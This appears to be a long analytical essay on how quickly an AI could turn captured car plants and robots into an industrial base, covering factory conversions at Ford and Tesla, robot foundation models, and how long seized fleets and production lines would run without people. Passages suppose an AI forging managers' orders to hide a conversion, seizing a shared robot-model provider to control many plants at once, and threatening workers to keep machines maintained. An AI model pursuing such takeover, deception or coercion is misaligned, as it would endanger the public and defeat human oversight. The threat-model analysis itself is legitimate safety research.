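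One of Epoch AI's examples is Ford's assembly plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which it says switched from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. That figure matches an estimate the workers' union gave before the work started, reported in Ford Authority's *Ford Louisville Assembly Plant Will Close Later This Year For Retooling* (2025). The conversion has taken longer. *Ford Fathom on Track* (Newcomb, 2026), published on Ford's website, reports that production stopped in late 2025 and that only an empty shell remained by February 2026. Ford expects to build the first prototypes there in early 2027, more than a year after production stopped, and vehicles for customers later in 2027.

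In August 2026 Ford first said the conversion was finished and then said it was still under way, Kothari reports in *Ford Converts Louisville Plant For The $28,000 Fathom Electric Truck*. By then crews had removed 25,000 tons of equipment in more than 2,600 truckloads. Lee (2026) reports in *Ford Built 5,000 Fathom Castings, But None Will Reach Customers* that by late October Ford had made over 5,000 of the truck's large aluminium castings, all for prototypes. Ford has since sent the plant its first battery cells, also for prototypes (Ford, 2026).

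Ford's Louisville plant may take longer to convert than a typical factory because Ford is changing how it builds vehicles as well as which ones. Three separate lines will replace the single moving line, and workers have had to retrain.

Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, is closer to what an AI would want, because Tesla is replacing a car line with one for its Optimus humanoid. Tesla built its last Model S and Model X cars there in early May 2026 and removed their assembly line in 46 days, according to Noqta (2026). Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that by August the factory was making several hundred robots a week, up from a few dozen in the spring. But workers were finding misaligned parts, and suppliers could not maintain quality at higher volumes.

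Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in October that the company had installed most of a line meant to make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. He expected that reaching that rate would take at least another year. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, adds that the hands, the custom gears and the robot's durability still need work.

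Getting parts is much of the problem. When Tesla started making electric cars, it could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from firms that already made them. "With Optimus, there is no supply chain," Musk said on Tesla's July earnings call (Tesla, 2026). The robot has about 10,000 parts, and *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) explains that output will depend on whichever part is hardest to get. Tesla's third-quarter results left the space for Optimus capacity blank.

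Both companies began by clearing out the old production line, but they kept the building, its electricity supply and many of the workers. If an AI had to do the same, a car plant's existing machines would contribute much less to robot production than one would expect from their number, and the AI would need new machines from somewhere else.

### A billion robots or half a million

Todd based his estimate of a billion robots a year on weight, as Shulman did. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, and at 1,500 kilograms each they weigh 135 billion kilograms. Todd supposed that a robot weighs 80 kilograms and that half the industry's capacity would be lost in the conversion:

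135 billion × 0.5 / 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year

He rounded this to a billion.

Epoch AI instead estimated how many humanoid robots could be built from today's supply of parts. The scarcest parts are reducers, the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints that turn a motor's speed into force. The basic humanoid in its estimate needs six planetary reducers, which suit heavily loaded joints such as the hips, and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for about 500,000 humanoids. The table shows how many humanoids today's supply of each part would allow.

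| Part | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers (compact gears for joints such as wrists) | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders (position sensors) | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

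These limits assume that humanoids get the world's entire supply of reducers. Industrial arms need reducers too, so making 500,000 humanoids would leave hardly any for new arms. With more capable hands, each robot could need three or more times as many reducers, although many warehouse and factory jobs don't require such hands.

The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly two thousand, mainly because Todd estimated how many robots the car industry might make after several years of conversion, while Epoch AI estimated the most that existing suppliers could support now. Both could be right, but only if the suppliers also expand enormously.

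Todd's method also assumes that the capacity to make a kilogram of car can be converted to make half a kilogram of robot. Much of a car's weight is in its body, engine, glass and seats, and a press that stamps doors can't cut precision gears. Car gearbox plants already cut gears, and some could perhaps switch to making reducers, the gear units used in robot joints. Epoch AI points out that reducers need neither clean rooms nor the extreme precision of computer chips.

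A third estimate uses floor space. Epoch AI expects a robot factory to make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, and car factories make about 0.1 cars. If every car plant in the world switched to humanoids, they would make about 80 million a year, roughly a tenth of Todd's figure. This estimate is weak because it relies on one company's target for its first robot factory, a target that Epoch AI reduced by 40%. Still, it suggests that robots might need far more factory space than their weight implies, even with plenty of parts.

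Building a billion humanoids a year would require about 2,000 times today's output of the scarcest reducers. Reaching that level would take more than seven years if output grew as fast as American fighter production did during the war, and five years if it grew as fast as synthetic rubber production did. Todd's suggestion of a billion robots within five years therefore requires the reducer industry to match the fastest growth in Epoch AI's table for five years. Epoch AI expects reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030, and thinks a surge in demand could plausibly multiply it by 10 to 30.

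One of Todd's readers was much more pessimistic and thought that mass-producing robots would take 20 years. The reader argued that factories are rarely the bottleneck, because large car plants depend on several layers of suppliers spread across a region. The reader also compared robots to surgical machines, which people build by hand to very fine tolerances. Fremont supports the point about suppliers. But a plant that makes hundreds of robots a week within months of closing a car line is well past building them by hand, so 20 years seems too long.

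### How much time AI could save

In all these conversions, workers and suppliers wanted the work and the owners wanted the product. Epoch AI also assumes willing people in its estimates for robot production. It calculates that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 40,000 workers to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

A capable AI could save the most time on design and programming. It might do the work of Willow Run's 900 tool designers in days, and test thousands of robot programs in simulation before anyone moved a machine. It could also negotiate with every supplier at once and spot likely parts shortages early.

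Making dies and fixtures would be harder to speed up. An AI could divide the work among more toolmakers, find mistakes before anyone cuts metal, and coach inexperienced fitters. But machine tools and skilled people are limited, and many plants converting at once would compete for them.

AI could also shorten trial runs by finding the cause of each fault faster. But some faults appear only after a machine has been running for a while. Musk wants to be sure that Optimus won't wear out after a month of use, and the most direct way to find out is to run robots for a month. Engineers can wear out parts faster by overloading them, but the results are less reliable. An AI in a hurry might accept robots that broke down often, which would save time at the factory but create more repair work later.

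Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the whole build-up 2 to 10 times faster than any in history. At Fremont, even if Tesla meets its earliest date, at least 17 months will pass between the old line's last car and full production of robots. Twice the speed would reduce that to less than nine months, and ten times the speed to about 52 days, barely longer than Tesla took just to remove the old line. Better planning could shorten the removal too, but while people do the physical work, the lower end of Todd's range is much more plausible.

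An AI that had broken into a plant's computers would speed up its conversion less than one the owners had put in charge. It might forge instructions from managers, but it would have to keep up the deception for months while the plant made nothing to sell. Thousands of truckloads of discarded machinery would be impossible to hide, but they wouldn't look suspicious if the company had announced a new product.

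## Whether general-purpose robots would make the stock easier to retask

At Louisville and Fremont, most of the work of switching products was changing the hardware, because engineers build a conventional production line around one product. A general-purpose robot is meant to need only a new instruction to switch tasks. If it has a suitable gripper and can reach the parts, whoever controls its software could have it pack boxes in the morning and assemble gearboxes in the afternoon.

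No robot is that versatile yet, but the robot foundation models that would make one possible improved quickly in 2026. Some can also run ordinary industrial arms, so they might affect machines that factories already own.

### From demonstrations to movement

Training usually begins with a person remotely steering a robot's arms through a task, such as folding a shirt, while the robot records its camera images and joint movements. From many such recordings, a model learns which movements should follow which images.

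Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent model from the American start-up Physical Intelligence. It has about 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of them come from an existing model that had already learned to relate pictures to words. A smaller part, with 860 million parameters, produces the movements. Training approximately maximises the average of

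log π(*a* | *o*, *C*)

Here π is the probability the model gives to the movements *a* that the robot made next, *o* is the robot's recent camera images and joint positions, and *C* is the context, which includes the instruction. The model plans 50 small movements at a time, enough for one second on most of the robots. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before switching to a newer plan.

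For longer jobs, a slower model breaks an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door". Another model can generate images of what the cameras should see a few seconds later, which supply details that words leave out, such as how to grasp the handle. Google DeepMind also separates planning from movement, using one model to keep track of the whole job and another to move the arms and hands.

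Physical Intelligence also trained π0.7 on failed and clumsy attempts, labelled with their speed, quality and mistakes. When the robot is working, its developers prompt the model for top quality and no mistakes. In a laundry test, adding poorer recordings could make a model trained without the labels worse, but a model trained with the labels kept improving. An AI that controlled a large fleet could therefore learn from its robots' failures as well as their successes.

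### What robots can do without an operator

A robot doing housework in a video may be controlled by its own software or by a person. 1X's humanoid robot NEO has loaded a dishwasher and folded laundry while controlled by someone wearing a virtual-reality headset. This shows that its body can do these chores, but gives little evidence that its software can.

The table covers robots running on their own software. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* quotes DeepMind's results for its July model. Parada (2026) announced the November version in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, and 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives some results for it. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial at two Mercedes-Benz factories. Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) covers humanoids from the American company Figure.

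| Model | Task | Conditions | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | Tasks in its training data | Developer's tests | Often above 90% | Ai and colleagues |
| π0.7 | New tasks, or known tasks on a new robot | Developer's tests | 60–80% | Ai and colleagues |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Precise insertion | Two-finger gripper | 89.6% | eesel AI |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Handling a ziplock bag | Five-finger hand | 40% | eesel AI |
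| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Closing a toolbox | Developer's tests | 93%, up from 0% | 智东西 |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | Developer's tests | 52%, up from 0% | 智东西 |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 with a planning model | Sorting metal brackets | Working car production lines | 96% | 凤凰网 |
| Helix 2.5 | Whole household tasks | 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% | Salvador |

Physical Intelligence also compared π0.7 with ten of its most experienced operators, who had an average of 375 hours of practice. The task was to fold a shirt with a pair of large robot arms. The operators had never used these arms for this, and the model had no laundry data from the arms. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and the model 80%, changing its grip to suit the arms. The model therefore did about as well as experts on a first attempt, though the operators would presumably have improved with practice.

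An 80% success rate is still far too low for most factories. If assembling a product took ten steps and each worked 70% of the time, only about 3% of attempts would succeed without a retry (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). At 98% per step, about 82% would. Retries help only if the robot notices its mistakes, and *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the July version of DeepMind's planning model scored 57.4% on judging a task's progress.

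### Teaching a robot a new job

Retasking by instruction works only if the robot follows the instruction instead of repeating what it usually does. Physical Intelligence tested this with a table-clearing task in which the training data always showed rubbish going into the bin and dishes into a tub. When told to do the opposite, earlier models often still sorted the items the usual way, while its π0.7 model did much better.

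π0.7 could also do some short tasks that nobody had deliberately trained it for, such as scooping rice into a cooker. It couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer just because someone asked. But a person could talk it through the job one step at a time, and the developers then used those spoken steps to train the planning model. Afterwards the robot did about as well without the person, although nobody had demonstrated the movements.

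Factory work needs more preparation. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service that lets other companies adapt its models. They record demonstrations, train the model, test it on a robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next. After four days of this, a company called Almond had its two-armed robot smoothing the rough edges of spacers used in the robot itself. At Mercedes the extra training took a few weeks. Jeff Cardenas, who runs the humanoid maker Apptronik, said performance fell only slightly when the robots moved to the real production line.

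Teaching a robot a task in days or weeks is much faster than the year or more Ford needs at Louisville, but a car plant has thousands of tasks. An AI could teach many robots at once and copy what one learned to the rest, though it would still need somebody to bring them the right parts.

Existing arms could also become easier to retask. The arms that folded shirts were UR5es, which factories already use, and Ai and colleagues suggest that skills learned on cheap, light robots could transfer to heavy industrial ones. Google DeepMind (2025) found that a humanoid and another pair of arms could also perform tasks the company had taught to only one type of robot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* describes a model that adapts to a new robot from fewer than 200 examples.

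Robot foundation models could make some of the world's 5 million industrial robots easier to retask, but retasking them would still take more than new software. An arm that welds car doors would need a gripper, cameras and different parts before it could assemble anything. It might need fewer new clamps, though, because a robot that can find a part doesn't need the part to be in exactly the same place every time.

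### How much industrial work needs hands

An AI that only wanted to build more machines would not have to automate every job. Binder notes that industrial growth does not depend on whether AI can replace babysitters or lawyers. The American input-output tables he used also show that a self-expanding industrial economy, if it kept today's production methods, would mostly need workers in construction, machinery and other heavy industry.

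O*NET, a US government database, lists the activities that make up each occupation. Weighting each activity by the number of people who do it gives a rough breakdown of the work:

| What the work requires | Share of labour |
|---|---|
| No body, or not needed at all | More than half |
| Operating a machine, such as a crane | 6% |
| Perception, such as reading an instrument | 8% |
| Movement and dexterity | 33% |

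About half of the work in the last row is in factories, where engineers can control the surroundings. Another 32% is outdoors, and 18% is installation, maintenance and repair. Factory work that needs hands is therefore only about a sixth of all the labour in this economy.

The breakdown shows what kind of body each task would need if AI could think as well as a person, so it doesn't show that current AI could do the half that needs no body. In August 2026 Binder judged that existing systems were not close to the required ability, and said he had tried and failed to automate his own job.

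An AI would also have to deal with commandeered machines that nobody had adapted for it. It could drive a crane, for example, only after someone had fitted the crane with cameras and remote controls. The small shares can be misleading too, because a factory may stop when one essential task goes undone. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. But that assumes willing workers, and an AI that had openly turned on people could not count on having them.

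### Two fingers or five

The usual reply to Brooks's doubts about robots without a sense of touch is that most factory work doesn't need a human hand. The π0.7 results give this some support, since the robots could make espresso, peel vegetables and fold boxes, all with simple two-finger grippers. Binder points out that amputees farm and weld with split hooks, and that people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. These examples show that a skilled controller can do a lot with a crude hand, but not that software will soon be as skilled as a person.

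Other sensors might make up for some of the missing touch. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, compared this to driverless cars that supplement their cameras with radar and laser sensors. Lee suggested that the human hand might be like a bird, in that aeroplanes outdo birds in many ways but nobody can build one that lands on a branch. But airlines don't need aeroplanes that can do that, and many factories could likewise manage without human-like hands.

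DeepMind's July results seem to favour grippers. The five-finger hand succeeded only 40% of the time with the ziplock bag and 36% of the time in a task that involved screwing something in. The gripper and the hand did different tasks, so eesel AI goes too far in concluding that the extra joints made fine work worse. But the results suggest that robots will do useful work with grippers before anyone masters robotic hands.

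Factories can also avoid the need for dexterity. A fitter can mount a screwdriver on a robot arm's wrist so that the arm doesn't have to hold it, and automatic screwdrivers can already detect a crooked screw from the resistance. This helps people designing a new line more than an AI that has just taken over an old one.

Wire harnesses, the bundles of cable in cars and many other machines, challenge the view that grippers are enough. Machines can cut, strip and join the wires, but people still lay them along their routes. A cable has no fixed shape, and designs vary so much that a machine built for one harness may be useless for the next. Laboratory robots are only starting to route single wires into clamps.

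Part of the difficulty is predicting how a cable will move, and better AI might solve that part without better hands. Robots that fold shirts have already made some progress with soft materials. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a similar problem for robots separating two pieces of fabric in Chinese garment factories. Too much force distorts the cloth, and too little fails to grip it. Harnesses would probably delay an AI that wanted to make cars or robots, but not stop it permanently.

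Brooks's argument is much stronger for work done by feel, such as plugging in a connector behind a panel or starting a bolt inside a cabinet. The arm often blocks the camera's view, and most grippers have almost no sense of touch. Intelligence helps less when the robot lacks the information it needs. The equipment an AI could commandeer today was made for people, who can work by touch, though engineers could design new equipment with guide pins and modules that slide into place.

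Simple grippers will therefore probably be enough for most routine factory work once the software is much better. The remaining tasks are few, but many of them come up when someone installs or repairs the machines that do everything else.

### Humanoids at work

*Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that humanoid shipments quadrupled this year but that most of the robots are still in laboratories and showrooms. The ones in factories mostly have narrow jobs.

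Humanoid robots at Xiaomi's car factory in China sorted parts for a full eight-hour shift. *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) gives their success rate as 90.2% in March and 98% by July. If a robot handled one part a minute, a 98% rate would still mean about ten failures per shift.

In the Mercedes trial, on production lines in Hungary and Germany, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids moved metal brackets from bulk containers into trays in the order the line needed them. DeepMind and its partners call this a proof of concept and haven't disclosed how long it ran or how many attempts the robots made. At the same pace of one part a minute, the 4% failure rate would mean about 19 failures in eight hours.

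These companies have reasons to use humanoids besides saving money. Xiaomi makes its own, and Mercedes is testing a technology it may want later. The trials show that humanoids can do simple factory work, but not that they are cheaper than people. Investors are betting that general-purpose robots will pay off eventually. In October, the maker of π0.7 was discussing a $20bn valuation despite having no revenue (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*).

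General-purpose software may earn money sooner in machines other than humanoids. Actor has used models from its partner Physical Intelligence in a wheel loader that scooped material into a lorry on a commercial job in Utah, with nobody in the loader's cab. A wheel loader can't do many kinds of work, but it is far stronger than a humanoid.

The number of robots sold is a poor measure of how much work they do. O'Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, discusses an alternative proposed by the Chinese manufacturer Agibot, which multiplies the number of active robots by their hours of autonomous work and by their output relative to a person's. By this measure, 1,000 humanoids that each work autonomously for four hours a day at half a person's speed do as much as 250 people working eight-hour days. O'Shei warns that the hours a robot is switched on can include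 operator interventions, resets, and pauses for overheated motors to cool. An AI that commandeered the robots would also have to let their motors cool, and it might have no operators to step in when the robots failed.

### One model in many robots

Shared robot foundation models would weaken the protection factories get from having different machines and owners. Nearly 20 companies and partners have used Physical Intelligence's models in machines including kitchen robots, warehouse robots and heavy vehicles. In most of the examples the company has published, from Japan to Switzerland, the model ran on remote servers and sent its commands over the internet. The company can also update its models quickly.

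Whoever controlled those servers could steer every connected robot at once and retask many of them. If an AI had an independent 90% chance of taking over each of ten plants, it would get all ten about 35% of the time. If one provider's servers ran the robots in all ten, and the AI had a 90% chance of taking over that provider, its chance of getting all ten would be 90%.

A shared fault could have the same effect without a break-in. Robots running copies of one model would be an extreme case of Christiano's worry about AIs trained in similar ways. A model as small as π0.7 seems very unlikely to plan a revolt. The danger is greater if much larger models plan for many robots, as DeepMind's planning model can already do for small teams.

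Central control also helps defenders, since a provider could cut off every robot at once. Robots that depend on remote servers are easy to interrupt, and some of Physical Intelligence's early customers had network trouble. Google DeepMind's on-device model avoids this dependence by running on the robot itself. Neither an intruder nor the provider could direct or stop such robots from a central server, but a harmful update could still reach all of them.

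Few robots share a model so far. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, reports that DeepMind's July model worked on robots from several makers and had over 100 testers. The article also mentions American action against Chinese-made robots on security grounds. Restricting robots by country of origin would not remove the risk from a shared model, because robots from many countries could run it.

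Developers have begun testing whether people can talk a robot into doing harm. One test contains hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's general models, resisted 99.5% of them. DeepMind's earlier robot planning model resisted 82%, according to 凤凰网. The test is less relevant to an AI trying to build up an industrial base, because most of its orders would be harmless in themselves, and a robot that refused every dangerous request would still assemble gearboxes for whoever told it to.

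## How long commandeered machines would keep running

An AI that seized machines would have to keep them working until it had secured its position or built replacements. Maintenance manuals and several recent robotaxi failures show fairly well what today's machines need from people and how soon they need it.

### The first day

Without people to charge them, most of Waymo's robotaxis would stop after about a day of normal driving. Staff at the company's depots vacuum the cars and plug them in (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026). Waymo's 3,000 cars were driving over four million miles a week in February, or about 190 miles a day each, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). An electric car of this kind can go roughly 200 to 250 miles on a charge. On 4 July 2026, dozens of the cars stalled in the traffic after San Francisco's fireworks, several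 of them with flat batteries, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026).

The cars also need advice from people. Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time in February, one for every 43 cars, who advise the cars but don't drive them. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven American companies the office asked refused to reveal how often their staff step in. But California makes Waymo report it, and Hubbard gives the total for July to September 2026 as 161,824 stops, about 4 for every 100 rides. At 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, a car that drives 190 miles a day stops for help about once a day.

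If remote staff stopped answering self-driving cars' requests for advice, many of the cars would be stranded within a day, because companies often design them to pull over if they can't reach staff in time. But a capable AI could give that advice by computer, probably faster than 70 people can. It couldn't plug in a charging cable remotely, so the need for charging would be harder to get around.

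### Cars that stop together

A substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes asked staff to confirm that it was safe to cross, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer.

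Over 1,500 robotaxis stalled during San Francisco's December power outage, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, which may involve fewer cars because one car can stop several times. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters heading to the fire that had caused the blackout. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

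Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", in which the company couldn't help so many cars at once. An AI running many copies of itself might have coped better if it could reach the cars, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks. Remote advice also could not have moved the 63 cars, about 4% of the stoppages, that needed someone to move them in person. If the same share of ordinary stops needed this, each car would need a visit about once a month. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a blackout is much harder on the cars than a normal day.

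The Wuhan stoppage on the evening of 31 March 2026 affected at least 100 Apollo Go cars, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Smy, of the motoring site CarExpert, puts the local fleet at around 1,000 cars and the length of the outage at about two hours. Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police and company staff had to go out to the cars. Analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suspected that a communications or software fault had triggered an automatic safe stop, but investigators had not yet established the cause.

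Cars that run the same software share its weaknesses. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes and didn't always stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company had suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide earlier that month, after California's regulators stepped in. An AI could ignore regulators, so the suspension is weak evidence of how long the cars could physically keep running. Floods, however, can physically stop them. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes several cars that couldn't get through flooded streets during a storm.

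### A line of 100 machines and a fleet of 100

A production line and a fleet of vehicles can last for very different lengths of time even if their machines are equally reliable. Suppose, for illustration, each machine fails on average once in 10,000 hours. A line with 100 machines in series stops when any one of them fails, so it stops on average every 10,000 / 100 = 100 hours, or about four days.

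Now suppose that 100 independent vehicles have the same failure rate and nobody repairs them. After 700 hours, about a month, the number still working is

100 × e^(−700/10,000) ≈ 93

Half of the machines would still work after more than nine months, but the line has only about a 1 in 1,100 chance of running for 700 hours without stopping (e^(−7) ≈ 0.0009).

Real lines do somewhat better than this, because many have duplicate machines or stores of half-finished parts that let the other stations carry on for a while. Real fleets do worse, because their failures aren't independent. At the failure rate above, 1,000 cars in Wuhan would have had one breakdown every ten hours. About 100 stopped in a single evening, so the stoppages must have had a common cause. Stalled cars can also trap working ones. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco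 were blocking other robotaxis.

Repairs change the comparison. If a technician is always on hand and fixes each fault in an hour, the line runs for 100 hours out of every 101, or about 99% of the time. The line still needs people, though very few.

### Weeks without cleaning or supplies

Warehouse robots can generally drive themselves to a charger, so they wouldn't have the robotaxis' charging problem on the first day. But warehouses still need people to clear the floor and maintain the equipment. When goods fall off shelves at Amazon, a worker walks in to pick them up, wearing a vest that signals nearby robots. Amazon says its highly automated warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, needs 30% more maintenance and engineering staff than its older sites.

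In factories, the tools often wear out before the robots do. The copper caps on a spot-welding gun last for thousands of welds, which a busy robot can make in about a day. Machine tools use up cutting edges, coolant and filters. Some production cells change worn tools automatically, but only until the spares run out.

The robots also need regular maintenance. Schneider Electric's *Maintenance Plan* for a robot with parallel arms includes weekly cleaning and a weekly check for bent or missing parts. DENSO Robotics' *Interval and Purposes* requires a trained worker to inspect its robots daily. Missing an inspection wouldn't itself stop a robot, but small problems would go unnoticed until they became breakdowns.

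Drone batteries wear out quickly. A battery good for 500 charges lasts 50 days on a drone that flies ten times a day and recharges after each flight. Most delivery drones also need someone to load each parcel.

"Dark" factories, which run with the lights off because nobody is working inside, are the best evidence that machines can run unattended for weeks. The Japanese company FANUC has run one since 2001 in which robots make other robots, reportedly for up to 30 days without supervision. For a line of 100 stations to average 30 days between stops, each station could fail only about once every eight years, unless it could recover from most faults by itself. FANUC's engineers designed the plant to run this way, but people still deliver materials, take away finished robots and service the machines. Philips' highly automated razor factory in the Netherlands, with 128 robot arms, still had several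 dozen workers on each shift in 2012. An AI that took over factories at random would get very few like FANUC's.

### Grease, bearings and gearboxes

Robot arms last for years if people maintain them. The table combines Schneider Electric's maintenance plan with intervals from the robot makers ABB (2014) and Yaskawa, the drive maker SEW-EURODRIVE (*Inspection and maintenance intervals*), and the trade guide *Maintenance and Troubleshooting for 6-Axis Robot Arms*. These sources cover different models, so no single robot needs everything listed.

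| Operating hours | If the robot never stopped | Work needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4 months | Check bearings | Schneider Electric, SEW-EURODRIVE |
| 6,000 | 8 months | Refill grease | Yaskawa |
| 11,520 to 12,000 | 16 months | Change grease | *Maintenance and Troubleshooting for 6-Axis Robot Arms*, Yaskawa |
| 20,000 | 2.3 years | Change gearbox oil | ABB |
| 20,000 | 2.3 years | Replace gearboxes and motors | Schneider Electric |
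| 36,000 | 4.1 years | Replace battery | Yaskawa |

The battery preserves the robot's record of its joint positions while the power is off. DENSO replaces it every two years. If the power failed after the battery had died, someone would have to recalibrate the robot before it could do precise work.

ABB calculates that its IRB 6700 arm averages 400,000 hours, or about 46 years, between failures, but it also says the gears need an inspection or overhaul after eight years on three shifts. The 400,000-hour figure is a rate of random failures among robots that people maintain, so it is a poor guide to how long any one robot lasts. At that rate, one arm in a group of 1,000 would fail about every 17 days. ABB's figure is also not based on failure records from real factories, and the grippers, cables and sensors around an arm may fail much more often.

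Manufacturers of robot arms set service intervals cautiously, because a customer would rather change a gearbox early than lose a day's production. An AI could keep the arms running past these intervals and slow them down to reduce wear. Many arms would probably work for years with old grease, though less and less accurately.

Robotaxis wear out faster. At 190 miles a day, a car covers almost 70,000 miles a year, more than most tyres last.

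### The AI's own computers and electricity

An AI would also have to maintain the computers it runs on. One faulty processor can interrupt an entire training run. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 processors, unexpected problems interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Only three of these interruptions needed significant manual intervention, and software handled the rest.

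Copies of a finished model can keep running when some processors fail, since each copy needs only a small share of them. Even if each of Meta's 419 interruptions had destroyed a processor and nobody had replaced any, 97% of the processors would have survived the 54 days. At the same rate, about 84% would survive a year. The true losses would be smaller, because some of the interruptions weren't caused by broken hardware.

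In 2018 Microsoft sealed 864 servers in a nitrogen-filled container and left them on the seabed off Orkney for two years without maintenance. They failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar servers on land. Ordinary data centres aren't sealed, and their pumps, fans and filters need regular work, so cooling would probably fail long before most of the processors did.

Electricity is a bigger problem. Coal plants usually store enough fuel for weeks or a few months, but most gas plants rely on a pipeline. Large gas turbines typically need an inspection after running for about 8,000 hours, or 11 months. American nuclear reactors refuel every 18 to 24 months, which takes hundreds of extra workers. Hydroelectric dams and solar farms need the least attention. Solar panels lose only about half a percent of their output each year, although the inverters that connect them to the grid often fail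 after 10 to 15 years.

The power lines between power stations and data centres may well fail first. An AI in a grid control room could route power around a fallen line, but it couldn't put the line back up. Without repair crews, each storm would leave the grid with fewer routes, and one bad storm might black out a region. A data centre with its own solar farm and batteries would be much less exposed to these failures.

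### Spare parts, repair robots and people

An AI could take parts from broken machines to repair others. Suppose that each of 100 identical robots needs all ten of its modules to work, and that 10% of the modules have failed. Without swapping, only about 35 robots still work (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Moving good modules between robots would bring that to about 85. Replacing whole modules is also quicker than repairing them and takes less skill, which is why airlines and data centres often do it.

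Swapping parts between machines works well against random failures but much less well against wear, because robots of the same age need new gearboxes at about the same time. An AI could still keep only a fifth of the machines running for years by using the rest for parts. After that, it would need factories that could make new parts.

Someone or something also has to swap the parts. UBTech's Walker S2 humanoid can already change its own battery, and robots may soon be able to plug in cars or wipe sensors. Repairs are harder because they often involve working by feel. But suppose robots learned to repair each other. If each robot broke down after every 100 hours of work and took another robot five hours to fix, one repair robot could keep about 20 robots going, including itself, for as long as the parts lasted.

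Until then, the easiest solution would be to keep the human workers. An AI that controlled a company's computers could go on sending work orders and wages to production-line technicians and depot contractors. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed one such contractor, who had worked at Waymo's depots across San Francisco.

After an open attack, the AI might have to threaten workers to get machines maintained, and they would do the work poorly. A mechanic can leave a bolt loose or skip the grease, and the damage may not show for months. The AI might need only a handful of people at each plant, but the United States alone has about half a million industrial mechanics and maintenance workers, and the AI would need many of them to keep a large part of industry running.

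### How long each class might last

The ranges below are rough judgements based on this evidence. They assume today's machines in normal use, an AI that controls all the software and can guide the machines remotely, and nobody trying to stop them. For a fleet, the range is the time until about half the machines have stopped working. For a line, it is the time until the line stops for good. The column for willing crews assumes they can use existing spare parts and parts from broken machines, but can't get new ones. Every row except the last assumes the electricity stays on.

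| Class | No human help | Willing crews, no new parts | What fails first without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | 1 to 2 days | 1 to 3 years | Charging |
| Delivery drones | Hours | 2 to 12 months | Loading and batteries |
| Warehouse robots | Days to weeks | 2 to 5 years | Blocked floors and jams |
| Single robot arms | Days to weeks | 5 to 10 years | Jams, worn tools and the manual reset |
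| Production lines | Hours to days, about a month for the best dark factories | 1 to 3 years | Any one station |
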